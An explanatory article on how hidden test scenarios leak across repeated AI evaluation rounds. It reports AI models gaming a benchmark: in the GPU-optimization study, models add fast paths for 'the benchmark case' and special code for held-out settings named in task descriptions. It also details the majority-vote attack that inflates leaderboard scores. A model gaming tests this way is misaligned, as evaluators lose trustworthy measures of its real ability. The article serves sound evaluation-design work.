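# Information leakage across repeated evaluation rounds, and regenerating hidden test scenarios to counter it

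## How a multi-round evaluation works and why hidden scenarios lose their value

A multi-round evaluation tests several competing developers' systems more than once and gives the developers results in between. Research programmes use this format to compare AI decision-making agents, software that reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do. An evaluation team prepares the test situations, runs every agent on them and reports how each one did. The developers, here called the teams, then change their agents and return. A round is any occasion on which agents run and the teams receive something back. This includes a dry run, the rehearsal before the round that counts, because it also ends in a report.

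The evaluation team keeps the test situations secret. A team being tested that had them in advance could prepare an answer to each one, and its score would then be a poor measure of how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a testing service on this principle in July 2026. It offers to run developers' models, as a neutral third party, on unreleased data so that no developer can train on them (NIST, 2026). Teams still need something to practise on. NIST's *System Architecture* describes a testbed for detecting trojans (malicious behaviour planted in an AI model). The testbed has one queue for official runs on the secret data and another for debugging, where teams can check whether their software works on a small public dataset.

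Teams can learn about the hidden scenarios even if the data is kept secret. There is little point in holding several rounds unless the teams learn something from each one, and whatever they learn about their agents' results also gives them a little information about the test. Leakage is any information about the hidden scenarios that reaches the teams, by whatever route.

### In the Moment: who does what, and when

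In March 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened a programme called In the Moment. It covers software that makes decisions on which experts disagree, beginning with medical triage, which is deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA's call for bids, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), also defines the programme's terms. A scenario describes the conditions of an environment and one or more situations within it. A probe is a single question that requires a decision from a human or an agent. Most probes offer a short list of possible answers.

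*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards chosen human attributes, describes a typical case in which the casualties include a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. An agent set to give weight to moral desert treats the second person first, citing their greater "moral merit". Medical knowledge alone is not enough to judge that answer right or wrong. In the Moment therefore scores an agent's alignment, notionally from 0 to 1, by how closely the attributes shown in its answers match those of trusted human decision-makers.

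DARPA did not let any contractor both run the evaluation and build something being evaluated. It named the contractors in June 2023 in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*. Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the agents, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology (SoarTech) work out how to measure the human attributes, and CACI runs the evaluation.

People outside the evaluation team know a good deal about how the scenarios work. Under the 2022 plan, the two measurement teams write the scenarios and probes, while the evaluator supplies the simulated environment and reviews the designs. The agent builders get the scoring framework and may work through a set of probes to see how each answer changes the alignment score, but their agents must handle new scenarios in the evaluation itself. At SoarTech, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues wrote a standard set of triage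 scenarios, each a series of events facing a combat medic, and gave the human profiles they had measured to the partner team that was adjusting the AI systems (*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, 2025). This is ordinary collaboration, and DARPA required it.

How much leaks also depends on whose computer runs the agent. Kitware's published software, *ALIGN System*, writes scores to a file for the developer in training sessions, but not in evaluation sessions on CACI's server. By default, though, it saves the agent's inputs and outputs in both, so if Kitware's own staff run the evaluation session, the text of the hidden scenarios could end up on Kitware's disks. In a different programme, the Triage Challenge, DARPA (2026) has teams hand over their code, which then runs inside the evaluator's network. This prevents leakage through saved files, but each team still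 gets a report at the end with its agent's responses and performance figures.

Phase 1 was scheduled to last 24 months and include three evaluations. The evaluator had to deliver a written report within 45 days after each one, summarizing performance and analyzing each approach's strengths and weaknesses.

| Phase 1 event | Planned month | Report due | Next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric refinement evaluation | 12 | 13.5 | Dry run, two and a half months after the report |
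| Dry run | 16 | 17.5 | Final evaluation, about six weeks after the report |
| Final evaluation | 19 | 20.5 | Decision on Phase 2 at month 21, about two weeks after the report |

So the teams could be reading an analysis of their agents' weaknesses about six weeks before the test that would help decide whether their funding continued. (The announcement is not consistent on these dates. Elsewhere it puts the first evaluation at month 10 and gives the evaluator 30 days for each report, which would leave the teams two months.)

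Six weeks is plenty of time to revise agents of this kind. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the company's agents use a large language model to rate how well each option expresses an attribute, then pick the option closest to the target. A developer can change such an agent by swapping the language model or choosing different worked examples for its prompt. One sample configuration file in the company's software lists the model, the setting that controls how random its output is, and the number of samples to take. Editing the file takes minutes, so the developer can try dozens of versions before the final round.

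The public record of what happened next is incomplete. Kitware's software has settings for a metrics evaluation, a dry run and a Phase 1 evaluation, so the evaluations seem to have followed the three-step plan. The commands Kitware lists for its aligned agents in the Phase 1 evaluation refer to files from the dry run. Kitware may have entered much the same agents both times and so adapted little in between, but a shared file name is weak evidence of this. Kitware says Phase 2 began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move on to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the company's Phase 2 work as cybersecurity.

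*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the evaluation team, reports that 64 military medical personnel chose between agents to which they might delegate decisions, and preferred the aligned agent to an unaligned baseline in 85% of the choices. Leakage should distort this result less directly than it distorts an alignment score, because the result rests on what people chose after seeing the agents' decisions. Neither these slides nor Kitware's accounts mention whether scenarios from the dry run were reused in the final evaluation, and nothing in them suggests that leakage affected the outcome. In the Moment's public schedule is useful here because it shows how the opportunity for leakage arises.

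### Measured score, true score and adaptive reuse

In an invented programme, the evaluation team holds a hidden set of 400 scenarios, each with one yes/no probe. Five teams each enter one agent. There are three phases, each with a dry run and a final round, which makes six rounds and thirty scores. For every probe, the evaluation team has recorded the answer that fits the target human's attributes. An agent's score is the percentage of probes on which it gives that answer.

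This is simpler than In the Moment, where the alignment score compares distributions of attributes. Cohn and colleagues, for instance, turn a person's answers into a probability distribution and measure its distance from the agent's distribution. The reasoning about leakage is similar for both kinds of score, but the exact figures below hold only for a score that averages over scenarios.

The 400 scenarios matter only as a sample from a population, which is all the scenarios the evaluation team might have drawn by the same procedure. An agent's measured score is its average result on the 400. Its true score is its average over the whole population. The programme is meant to estimate the true score, which nobody can observe directly.

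Ordinary sampling theory gives the likely gap between an agent's measured score and its true score if its developers had no information about the 400 hidden scenarios when they built it. If the true score is 70%, the standard error of the measured score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The measured score will fall between roughly 65% and 75% about 19 times in 20, and it is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low.

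That calculation assumes the agent was developed independently of the 400 scenarios in the set. This is true in the first round if nothing has leaked, but may not be by the second. Suppose a team scores 70% in the dry run, uses that result to revise its agent, and scores 73% on the same scenarios in the final, matching the target answer on twelve more probes. The revision may have made the agent better at triage in general, in which case its true score has also risen. Or it may happen to suit those twelve probes and not help elsewhere. The programme manager cannot tell which from the two scores.

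Adaptive reuse means scoring new versions of an agent on the same hidden set after earlier scores have influenced how the team built them. The errors then no longer balance out, because teams keep the changes that raised the measured score and drop the ones that lowered it. Lucky changes survive along with good ones, so the measured score tends to drift above the true score. The hidden set loses value even if its scenarios stay secret, because a high score on it becomes weaker evidence of a good agent.

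Evaluation teams still have decent reasons to reuse scenarios. If the scenarios stay the same, a change in score cannot come from the test having become easier or harder. New scenarios also take a lot of work, particularly where the standard is human judgement, because trusted experts have to answer each new probe before anyone can score an agent on it. DARPA expected a reference group of perhaps three to five such experts, and wanted no more than hundreds of questions across all the scenarios in a domain. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but used fewer. Small sets make the problem with reuse worse, because a lucky change that gains an agent one probe raises its score by 2.5 percentage points in a set of 40, compared with 0.25 in a set of 400. The main remedy is to replace the scenarios with newly generated ones, though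 this has its own drawbacks.

### Training data, scores and content

People who worry that a test is compromised may mean any of three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most familiar way hidden scenarios lose their value is contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data and the model can reproduce answers it has already seen. This requires no feedback and no intent on the developers' part, and it can spoil even the first round, but only if the text of the items gets out. Keeping the data on the evaluator's machines, as NIST does, is a direct defence. Kitware downloads its language models and runs them locally, which also helps a little because the scenarios need not pass through a model company's servers.

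Teams can adapt to a hidden test set through their scores alone, without seeing a word of any scenario. In the invented programme, a team might have two versions of its agent with the same true score, and enter one in the dry run and the other in the final. If the dry-run version scored higher, the team will probably build on it in the next phase, although it was only luckier on these 400 probes. This isn't cheating, and a search of the training data wouldn't reveal it. A secure server doesn't prevent it either, because the official scores themselves reveal information about the set. The amount of leakage depends on how many scores the teams receive on the same set and how finely the evaluation team reports them, so the evaluation team has to keep a record of everything it reveals.

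Developers can also learn what the scenarios contain. They might read in a report that an agent did badly when one of the casualties was an enemy soldier, or an official might tell them whether the medic can call for evacuation. The team then writes practice cases on that theme. The damage depends on how typical the theme is. If enemy casualties are common throughout the population of scenarios, the practice makes the agent better at the real task, and its true score rises along with the measured one. Dry runs are largely meant to help teams in this way. But if enemy casualties appear in 60 of the 400 hidden scenarios and only rarely in the population, the team has practiced for a quirk of the sample, and most of the gain will vanish on a fresh set.

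A single dry-run report can contribute to both of the last two problems, since it usually contains a score and some explanation of it. Even if the evaluation team has kept every scenario off the internet, it may have told its five teams a good deal before the final round.

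## Recording what each round reveals

To limit what it reveals, an evaluation team must know what it has already revealed, and after two or three rounds nobody will remember. The team needs a log, opened before the first round, of every message that could carry information about the hidden set. Scores are easy to log, but many entries will come from routine work such as fixing software and answering emails.

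A message belongs in the log if it would have changed had the evaluation team drawn a different 400 scenarios from the same population. A team's score belongs there because it would probably change a little. An explanation of how scoring works would stay the same, so it reveals nothing about this set and doesn't need to be logged.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a study of AI systems that rewrite programs to raise their scores, distinguishes similarly between the general guidance in an evaluator's source code (the task definition and the scoring rule) and the fixed test cases. On a signal-processing benchmark, access to the code could inflate a system's score on the visible cases while worsening its results on new kinds of signal. On a circle-packing problem, where the evaluator only ever scores one arrangement, access changed the score by less than 1%. The study ran each configuration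 only three times, but the pattern is consistent with the harm coming from the test cases and not the general guidance.

### Where information gets out

| Route | What a team can learn from it | Can the evaluation team count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | How many target answers its agent matched | Yes |
| Scores by category | Which kinds of scenario its agent handles badly, and often how many of each kind there are | Yes |
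| Results for single probes | Exactly where its agent went wrong, and the right answers to yes/no probes if the team knows what its agent answered | Yes, and the count is large |
| Ranking | How its agent compares with the others | Yes |
| Written report | Why its agent failed and what the scenarios were about | Only the numbers in it |
| Answers to questions | Which situations occur in the hidden set, and which never do | Only if the possible replies come from a fixed list |
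| Bug fixes | Which feature of a hidden scenario broke the software | Rarely |
| Error messages | What the test software rejected, and sometimes what it wanted instead | Yes for a fixed list of codes, no for free text |
| Interface documentation | The types of probe, their order and the data that comes with them | No, but most of it would be the same for any hidden set |
| Sample scenarios | Style, length and common themes | Nothing to count if the samples come from a separate draw |
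| Dry-run content | The text of the scenarios, if a team can save its agent's inputs | No; write off every scenario the team could have saved |
| Shared staff and results | Whatever a colleague or another team knows | Results yes, by adding them up; people's knowledge no |

Error messages can leak answers without an evaluation's designer noticing at first. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo (2026) had AI agents submit recipes to a program that rejected them for breaking rules they could hardly have guessed, such as a ban on coconut milk in French cooking. Some agents got a plain-English explanation of the fault, and others also got the exact change to make. Adding the exact change raised the completion rate by 37 to 40 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but the gain for a small OpenAI model was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the experiment, the two kinds of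 message had performed roughly equally. Canedo investigated and found that answers had leaked into the benchmark, and the final version removes literal fixes from the plain-English explanations.

Interface documentation has to reveal a lot, because an agent must be able to read a probe to answer it. ICArUS, a US intelligence research programme, compared computer models of human reasoning with real people by testing both on predicting an opponent's attacks. The developers' guide by Bonaceto and Fine (2014), in *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)*, describes five missions and lists the probes in each in the order they appear. It also gives the trials on which a participant may review past attacks (the 10th, 20th and 30th in the fourth mission) and includes a sample exam. Nearly all of this would hold for any exam in the same format, but the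 outcomes of simulated confrontations would differ. Under the guide, evaluators may leave these outcomes out of the exam file for formal assessments and supply them during the run.

Documentation leaks information when the hidden cases differ from the public ones only in a setting that the interface or the task description names. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a study of AI-driven program optimization, avoids this in one task by changing the data distribution, which is not an interface setting. Labels can leak information too, since a team can learn something from a filename like "enemy_casualty_03" before anyone opens the file. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI reasoning competitions, says it identifies each of its game-like test environments by a four-character code. It keeps the environments' longer informal names private because they hint at the goal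 or the rules.

People can also leak information. The plan for In the Moment has contractors meet for three days about every six months, and a contract clause obliges them to share the information needed to fit their systems together. DARPA separates the evaluator from the agent builders down to individual staff, but that can't stop someone from answering a question informally.

Accounts that look like separate teams can also belong to one group. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) quote the organizers of ToothFairy2, a contest in analyzing dental scans, in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. The organizers counted only each team's latest submission, but later found accounts with identical scores across many classes and test cases. They concluded that the same group was probably behind them and removed the duplicates. A group with three accounts gets three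 sets of scores, so whoever keeps the log should assume that teams see each other's results unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A message that can take F different values carries at most log₂(F) bits, so a pass/fail result carries at most one bit and a grade from A to D at most two.

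In the invented programme with 400 yes/no probes, a total score is the number of matches, from 0 to 400. It has 401 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(401), or about 8.6 bits. A team that sees its score in all six rounds receives one of 401⁶ possible sequences, which carries at most about 52 bits. If the five teams pool their results, they have thirty scores and at most about 260 bits. If the evaluation team publishes everyone's scores, each team gets the same information without pooling.

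A table that marks each of the 400 probes right or wrong can be filled in 2⁴⁰⁰ ways, so it carries up to 400 bits, more than all thirty total scores together. An evaluation team that sends out this table even once, as a courtesy after a dry run, undoes years of care with the scores.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) provides a formal basis for this way of counting. If everything an analyst has learned from a dataset fits into k bits, the analyst could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, and that number limits how far the later results can mislead. The limit still applies when each step depends on the results of the one before, as it normally does when a team revises its agent between rounds. It also applies however cleverly the team studies its scores, because analysis can't extract information about the hidden set that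 the messages didn't contain.

Real feedback is less tidy than a whole number out of 400, and four details come up often:

- **Decimals.** For an alignment score between 0 and 1, the number of possible values depends on how many decimals the evaluation team prints. Two decimals allow 101 values, or 6.7 bits. Four allow 10,001, or 13.3 bits.
- **Overlap.** If the 400 scenarios fall into four categories of 100, the four category scores carry up to 26.6 bits. The total then adds nothing, since anyone can work it out from the four.
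- **Rankings.** Five teams can finish in 120 different orders if there are no ties, which is 6.9 bits. Again, this adds nothing if the scores are already public.
- **Decisions and silence.** A decision to keep or drop an agent is worth up to one bit, even if nobody explains it. If the evaluation team only contacts the teams whose agents did badly, hearing nothing is also a message.

It's easy to forget to record decisions because they don't look like feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) is about agents that repeatedly revise themselves and keep a new version only if it passes a benchmark. The agents see only the decision, but ten accept-or-reject decisions still have 1,024 possible histories. The paper's method divides the permitted error among all these histories, which is another form of the same accounting.

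A score on a small hidden test set reveals fewer bits, but the set also contains less information to leak. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated system for improving agents receives only the overall pass rate on its held-out tests after each revision. Its largest held-out set has 19 cases, so the pass rate has 20 possible values and can reveal at most 4.3 bits, compared with 19 bits for a list of which cases passed and failed.

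All these figures are upper bounds. A team that already expects to score between 65% and 80% has only 61 possible scores to distinguish, so it can learn at most 5.9 bits from its total score rather than 8.6. The evaluation team doesn't know what each team expects, so it has to record these upper bounds.

### What to do about free text

Written reports and answers to questions also have an upper limit on how much they can reveal, but it is too high to be useful. A one-page report of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits to store as plain text, sixty times the number needed to reveal the answer to every probe. The page may reveal almost nothing, or it may contain one sentence from which the teams can tell that no scenario allows evacuation.

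F, the number of messages the writer could have sent, is unknown. The writer has usually read the hidden scenarios and can't reliably say which of them influenced the wording. If a team asks whether the medic can call for evacuation, "No" may only repeat the manual, while "That doesn't come up" tells the team something about the hidden scenarios.

Bug fixes can also reveal information about the hidden scenarios. If an agent crashes in the dry run because a casualty has no pulse reading, the evaluation team has to fix the interface and tell the developers. Telling them that the interface now accepts missing pulse readings reveals that at least one hidden casualty lacks one. It is safer to list every field that the specification allows to be empty, because that list is the same for any hidden set.

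Three working rules keep most of this under control.

The plan for In the Moment includes regular teleconferences and at least one site visit per phase, besides the meetings already mentioned, so staff have many chances to reveal something in a helpful remark. They can listen to questions on any of these occasions, but should answer only in writing, through the channel that feeds the log.

**Send every answer to all the teams, and log it.** This is fairer, and it spares the evaluation team from guessing who told whom. It does mean that any slip reaches everyone at once. NIST's plan for a pilot test of applications built on language models offers a simple model for the log. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, open with a dated revision history. The entry for June 5, 2024 records a new requirement that every application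 go through all three levels of testing. Anyone who joins later can see what participants knew and when. (The plan also promises participants all the evaluation data. In a programme that meant to reuse its scenarios, that would be the last entry in the log.)

**Someone who knows the hidden set should review every message.** Nobody else can notice that a harmless-looking tip about enemy casualties happens to fit 60 of the 400 scenarios. A colleague who has never seen the hidden set should draft each answer from the published documentation, and the reviewer should only approve or block it, without editing. The draft then can't contain anything about the hidden set that the teams had not already received. The hidden set affects only whether the answer goes out, so the exchange reveals at most one bit about it, however long the answer is.

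This arrangement fails when the answer has to depend on the hidden set, for instance when a team believes the software misread its agent's reply to a probe. In such cases, the evaluation team can choose from three replies fixed in advance: no fault found, fault corrected, or correction to follow. A choice among three replies carries at most 1.6 bits.

After the first dry run in the invented programme, the log might look like this:

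| Message | Sent to | Possible values | Bits at most | Feature disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | Each team, its own only | 401 | 8.6 per team | None |
| Ranking of the five teams | All | 120 | 6.9 | None |
| Answer about evacuation, drafted from the manual | All | 2 (sent or blocked) | 1 | None |
| Note on a bug fix | All | Unknown | Not counted | Some casualties have no pulse reading |
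| Paragraph on weaknesses | Team C | Unknown | Not counted | Enemy casualties occur |

A team that doesn't share its scores has received about 17 countable bits. If all five teams pool their scores, the total is about 44, because the ranking then adds no information. The last two rows have no number, and entering a zero would be a mistake. The last column lets the evaluation team mark the scenarios with that feature. If the note about pulse readings concerns 3 scenarios out of 400, the evaluation team can remove them with little loss. Removing the 60 scenarios with enemy casualties would be a bigger loss, so the evaluation team may prefer to keep them and watch whether scores on them rise faster than on the rest.

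### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

The best-documented case of heavy reuse is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most of the puzzles are public, but the organizers held back 100 for scoring competition entries. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that all four major competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 puzzles, and that participants received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. They warn that teams could infer features of the hidden puzzles by seeing which changes to a program raised its score.

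A score out of 100 has 101 possible values and carries at most about 6.7 bits, so 10,000 of them carry at most about 67,000. (The leading entries of 2024 scored 53.5% and 55.5%, which suggests that half-points were possible. In that case the ceiling is nearer 7.7 bits a score.)

The figure of 67,000 is a channel capacity, the most the scores could have conveyed if every value had been equally likely and someone had collected them all. It doesn't measure what any team learned. In 2024, 1,430 teams made 17,789 entries, or about 12 each (ARC Prize, 2024). Even if every entry returned a score, the average team's own scores carried at most about 83 bits, although teams can also see each other's results on a leaderboard. Many of those scores must also have been close to what the team expected, and so carried less information.

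No one seems to know how many scores there were, either. The organizers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), puts the total for all four competitions "on the order of 10,000", but there were nearly 18,000 entries in 2024 alone. Many entries may have failed without returning a score, or the estimate may be too low, and a log of the scores would have settled the question.

A second set of 100 tasks, which the organizers added in mid-2024, gives a little evidence on whether the reuse did any damage. Competitors in earlier years had not adapted to these tasks. The winning team of 2024 scored 53.5% on the old tasks and 56% on the new ones, while the winner of 2020 scored 20% and 17%. With 100 tasks the standard error is four or five percentage points, so either difference could be due to chance. ARC Prize also suspects that the sets differ in difficulty. The results are too imprecise to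 establish or rule out that the leading programs had overfitted to the old tasks.

The organizers changed the arrangement anyway. The successor benchmark described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) uses one set of 120 tasks for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result. Entrants can still adapt to the first set, but they receive no scores on the second until the competition is over.

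## How feedback turns into higher scores without better agents

A team can use the bits in the log to raise its score without reading a scenario or making its agent better at triage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes a way to do this with random answers and a majority vote.

### Coin flips and a majority vote

Suppose a team in the invented programme could enter 100 answer sheets for the 400 yes/no probes, and that the evaluation team told it only whether each sheet had matched the target on more than half of them. The team could then do the following:

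1. Fill in all 100 sheets by flipping a coin for each answer.
2. Submit them and note which ones scored above half.
3. On every other sheet, change each yes to no and each no to yes.
4. Make a final sheet that answers each probe the way most of the 100 sheets now answer it.

(Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets. Flipping them is a variant that gets some use out of every sheet.)

A coin-flip sheet matches 200 of the 400 target answers on average, but luck typically moves the count about 8 up or down. A sheet that matched 192 will match 208 once the team has flipped it, so after the third step the average sheet matches about 208, or 52%. The final sheet combines these small advantages by taking a majority vote across the 100 sheets. For any one probe, about 52 sheets should have the target answer, give or take 5, and the vote is right if more than 50 do. This happens about 65% of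 the time, so the final sheet should match around 260 target answers.

The true score is still 50%. The coin flips were unrelated to triage, so the majority vote of 100 coin flips on a new probe is right only half the time. The team has gained 15 points on the hidden set from 100 one-bit messages.

The trick also works in real evaluations, where teams submit agents instead of answer sheets and may never see the probes. A developer can write an agent that scrambles the text of each probe into a number and answers yes if the number is even. Each new scrambling rule acts as a new random answer sheet. The final agent applies all 100 rules, reverses the answers from those that scored badly, and gives the majority answer.

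Most of the gain comes from combining the sheets, since a team that picked the best of its 100 sheets could expect to score only about 56%. With k sheets and n probes, the gain from the majority vote grows in proportion to √(k/n), so using four times as many sheets roughly doubles the gain until the score nears 100%. *The Ladder* includes a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final sheet scored well above its real accuracy on the leaderboard and no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a follow-up on how to defend leaderboards, calls the method the majority attack.

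Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect to entering coin flips, which no contractor is likely to do in a programme where experts also read the agents' decisions. If a developer tries ten small changes to a prompt, each might alter the agent's answers on a different 20 probes without making the agent better or worse overall. By luck, some changes gain a few probes and others lose a few. Given these results, it is sensible for the developer to keep the changes that raised the score and drop the rest. The agent then gains about 18 probes, or 4.4 points, with no change in its true score.

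Testing ten changes takes ten comparisons, but a team that receives six scores can make only five. Five comparisons would add about 2.2 points to the score, roughly the standard error of a single score on 400 probes. If teams receive only total scores, six rounds of honest tuning on 400 probes should inflate scores only modestly.

### Three language models and 53 faster programs

An automated search can make many more comparisons than a person, and it may exploit a test without being told to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, published in August 2026, Gallego had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs that run on a graphics chip. Ten of the 22 tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each round, the model saw the best program so far and how fast the latest version had run in a few test configurations, such as particular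 input sizes. It then wrote a new version, which replaced the best one only if its overall score was higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the surviving program in a held-out configuration, one not used in the search.

The task descriptions required programs that would work for any setting, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test. In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the test configurations. In 16 of those runs (30%), the improvement did not transfer, meaning that the program was less than 5% faster in the held-out configuration or gave wrong results there.

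| Why the gain failed to transfer | Programs | Example | Speed on test configurations | Speed on held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the tested settings and neglected others | 9 | Sumcheck, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Code that never ran during the search contained an error | 2 | A table-lookup proof | 36.5 times | Wrong results |
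| The method suited the statistics of the test data | 3 | Sorting curve points into buckets | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| The original was already near the hardware's limit in the held-out case | 2 | A number-theoretic transform | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

In the sumcheck task, adding one special case was enough to raise the measured speed without improving the program in general. The task has a setting called the degree, which was 2 in every configuration measured during the search and 3 in the held-out one. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for all other degrees. The program became eight times faster on the measured configurations but 10% slower than the original on the held-out one. The task description prohibited building such values into the program as constants, but the special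 case didn't break this rule because the program read the degree while running and then branched on it.

Some failures are not visible in the code. In another task, Opus rewrote a shared routine, which doubled the program's speed on the test configurations. The held-out configuration used the routine many more times at once, so it ran out of fast memory and slowed to a third of the original speed. The program contained no branch that a reviewer could have found, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out configuration.

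The 30% figure needs adjusting in both directions. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the held-out configuration left no room for improvement. Four other programs passed only because the task description had named the held-out configuration and the model wrote special code for it. Removing the two and adding the four gives 18 of 53, or about a third.

This rate shouldn't be applied to triage agents. Each task had only about three test configurations, and the models received separate results for each one, which is far more feedback per test case than a total score on 400 probes. The held-out configuration also differed from the others by design, so some of the failures came from a change in the kind of problem, whereas leakage in the stricter sense would also show up on new cases of the same kind. Gallego ran each model only once per task. When he repeated the sumcheck run, Opus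 found a different shortcut with almost exactly the same slowdown in the held-out case, so at least that failure wasn't a fluke.

### What happened when the descriptions named the held-out case

Three of the twelve cryptography descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. To find out whether this had caused the special code, Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out configuration removed, keeping everything else the same.

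With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs had a special branch for the held-out case, and all four branches disappeared when the names were removed. Yet the overall pass rate stayed about the same, at seven of nine with the names and eight of nine without.

The two results are compatible because special code didn't always help. In a hashing task, the held-out case needed the same core computation as the tested ones, so a general program handled it well. In a task from lattice cryptography, the held-out case needed different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program ran that case at 2.31 times the original speed when the description named it, and at 0.68 times when it didn't. The other two models happened to do the reverse, failing with the names and passing without them, so the totals stayed level. With nine runs in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect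 on the pass rate, but the effect on how the models wrote their programs is clear.

A leak can lead developers to rebuild some agents around the disclosed information without causing a jump in average scores. For example, if an official accidentally revealed that the final round would include enemy casualties, an evaluation team might compare average scores before and after, see no jump, and wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect. To find out whether any agents had been rebuilt around the disclosed feature, the team would have to inspect them or test them on scenarios without it.

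In one case, GPT-5.5 added a special branch only after the names were removed. In a hash-chain task, it wrote code for several digest widths, including the held-out width of 32 bytes, a standard value that could have come from public documents. It tuned the code for every width, and the resulting program was about 21 times faster in the held-out case. A program that handles every case well isn't overfitted, even if it lists the cases one by one.

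### Fresh photographs and a hundred competitions

Researchers have worried about test reuse for years, but the best-known attempts to measure the damage found very little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They gathered 10,000 new ImageNet photographs and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the original sources, followed the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on the new images.

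Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The newest models tended to lose less than older ones. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the highest-scoring model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning to the old test sets. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from.

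Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. Paid workers confirm what each ImageNet photograph shows, and choosing photographs on which more workers agreed was alone enough to raise average accuracy by about 14 points. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which their comparison couldn't detect. Ruling that out would require a second test set from the original sample of photographs.

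Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks entries on one part of the test data during a competition and on another part, used only once, when the competition ends. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting. The photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt studied fits this pattern. It had 1,785 scored entries from 200 teams, and the scores on the two parts differed by no more than chance would explain. A position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), still cites the ImageNet and Kaggle studies as evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with older benchmarks.

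In at least one recent contest with a small hidden set, an entry's public score held up on the private ranking, which is encouraging. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a Kaggle competition with 4,355 teams and about 500 hidden reasoning problems, all produced by the same generators as the public training problems. Patel's best model scored 0.85 on the public ranking and 0.86 on the private one. This is a single entry, but the scores may have matched partly because Patel could measure progress on spare training problems and so had little need to learn from the leaderboard.

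### Why reuse did so little harm, and whether the reasons carry over

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers mostly use a test set to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best. If they ignore every other result, they get much less information than they would from using every score. Out of 100 coin-flip sheets submitted in sequence, only about five would set a new record. A team that heard only about the records couldn't make the majority vote work, because it wouldn't know which of the other 95 sheets to flip.

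A team in a multi-round evaluation is unlikely to behave like this. It gets only a few results, months apart, and will study even the bad ones. The written report after a dry run is meant to explain failures, so the team learns something even when its score falls. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the protection also weakens when teams see scores on several criteria, because a version can then be the best in many ways.

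With a small test set, even a careful team will find it hard to accept only gains too large to be luck. Suppose two versions of an agent get different results on 60 of the 400 probes. Luck alone could easily separate their scores by 15 probes, so only a gain of about 4 percentage points or more would be clear. If the set had 40 probes and the versions differed on 6, the gain would have to be about 12 points. A developer who waited for gains that large would reject most real improvements.

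The other main explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both wrong about the same photograph. The average was 85% of photographs, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the photographs, and all were wrong about 4.7%.

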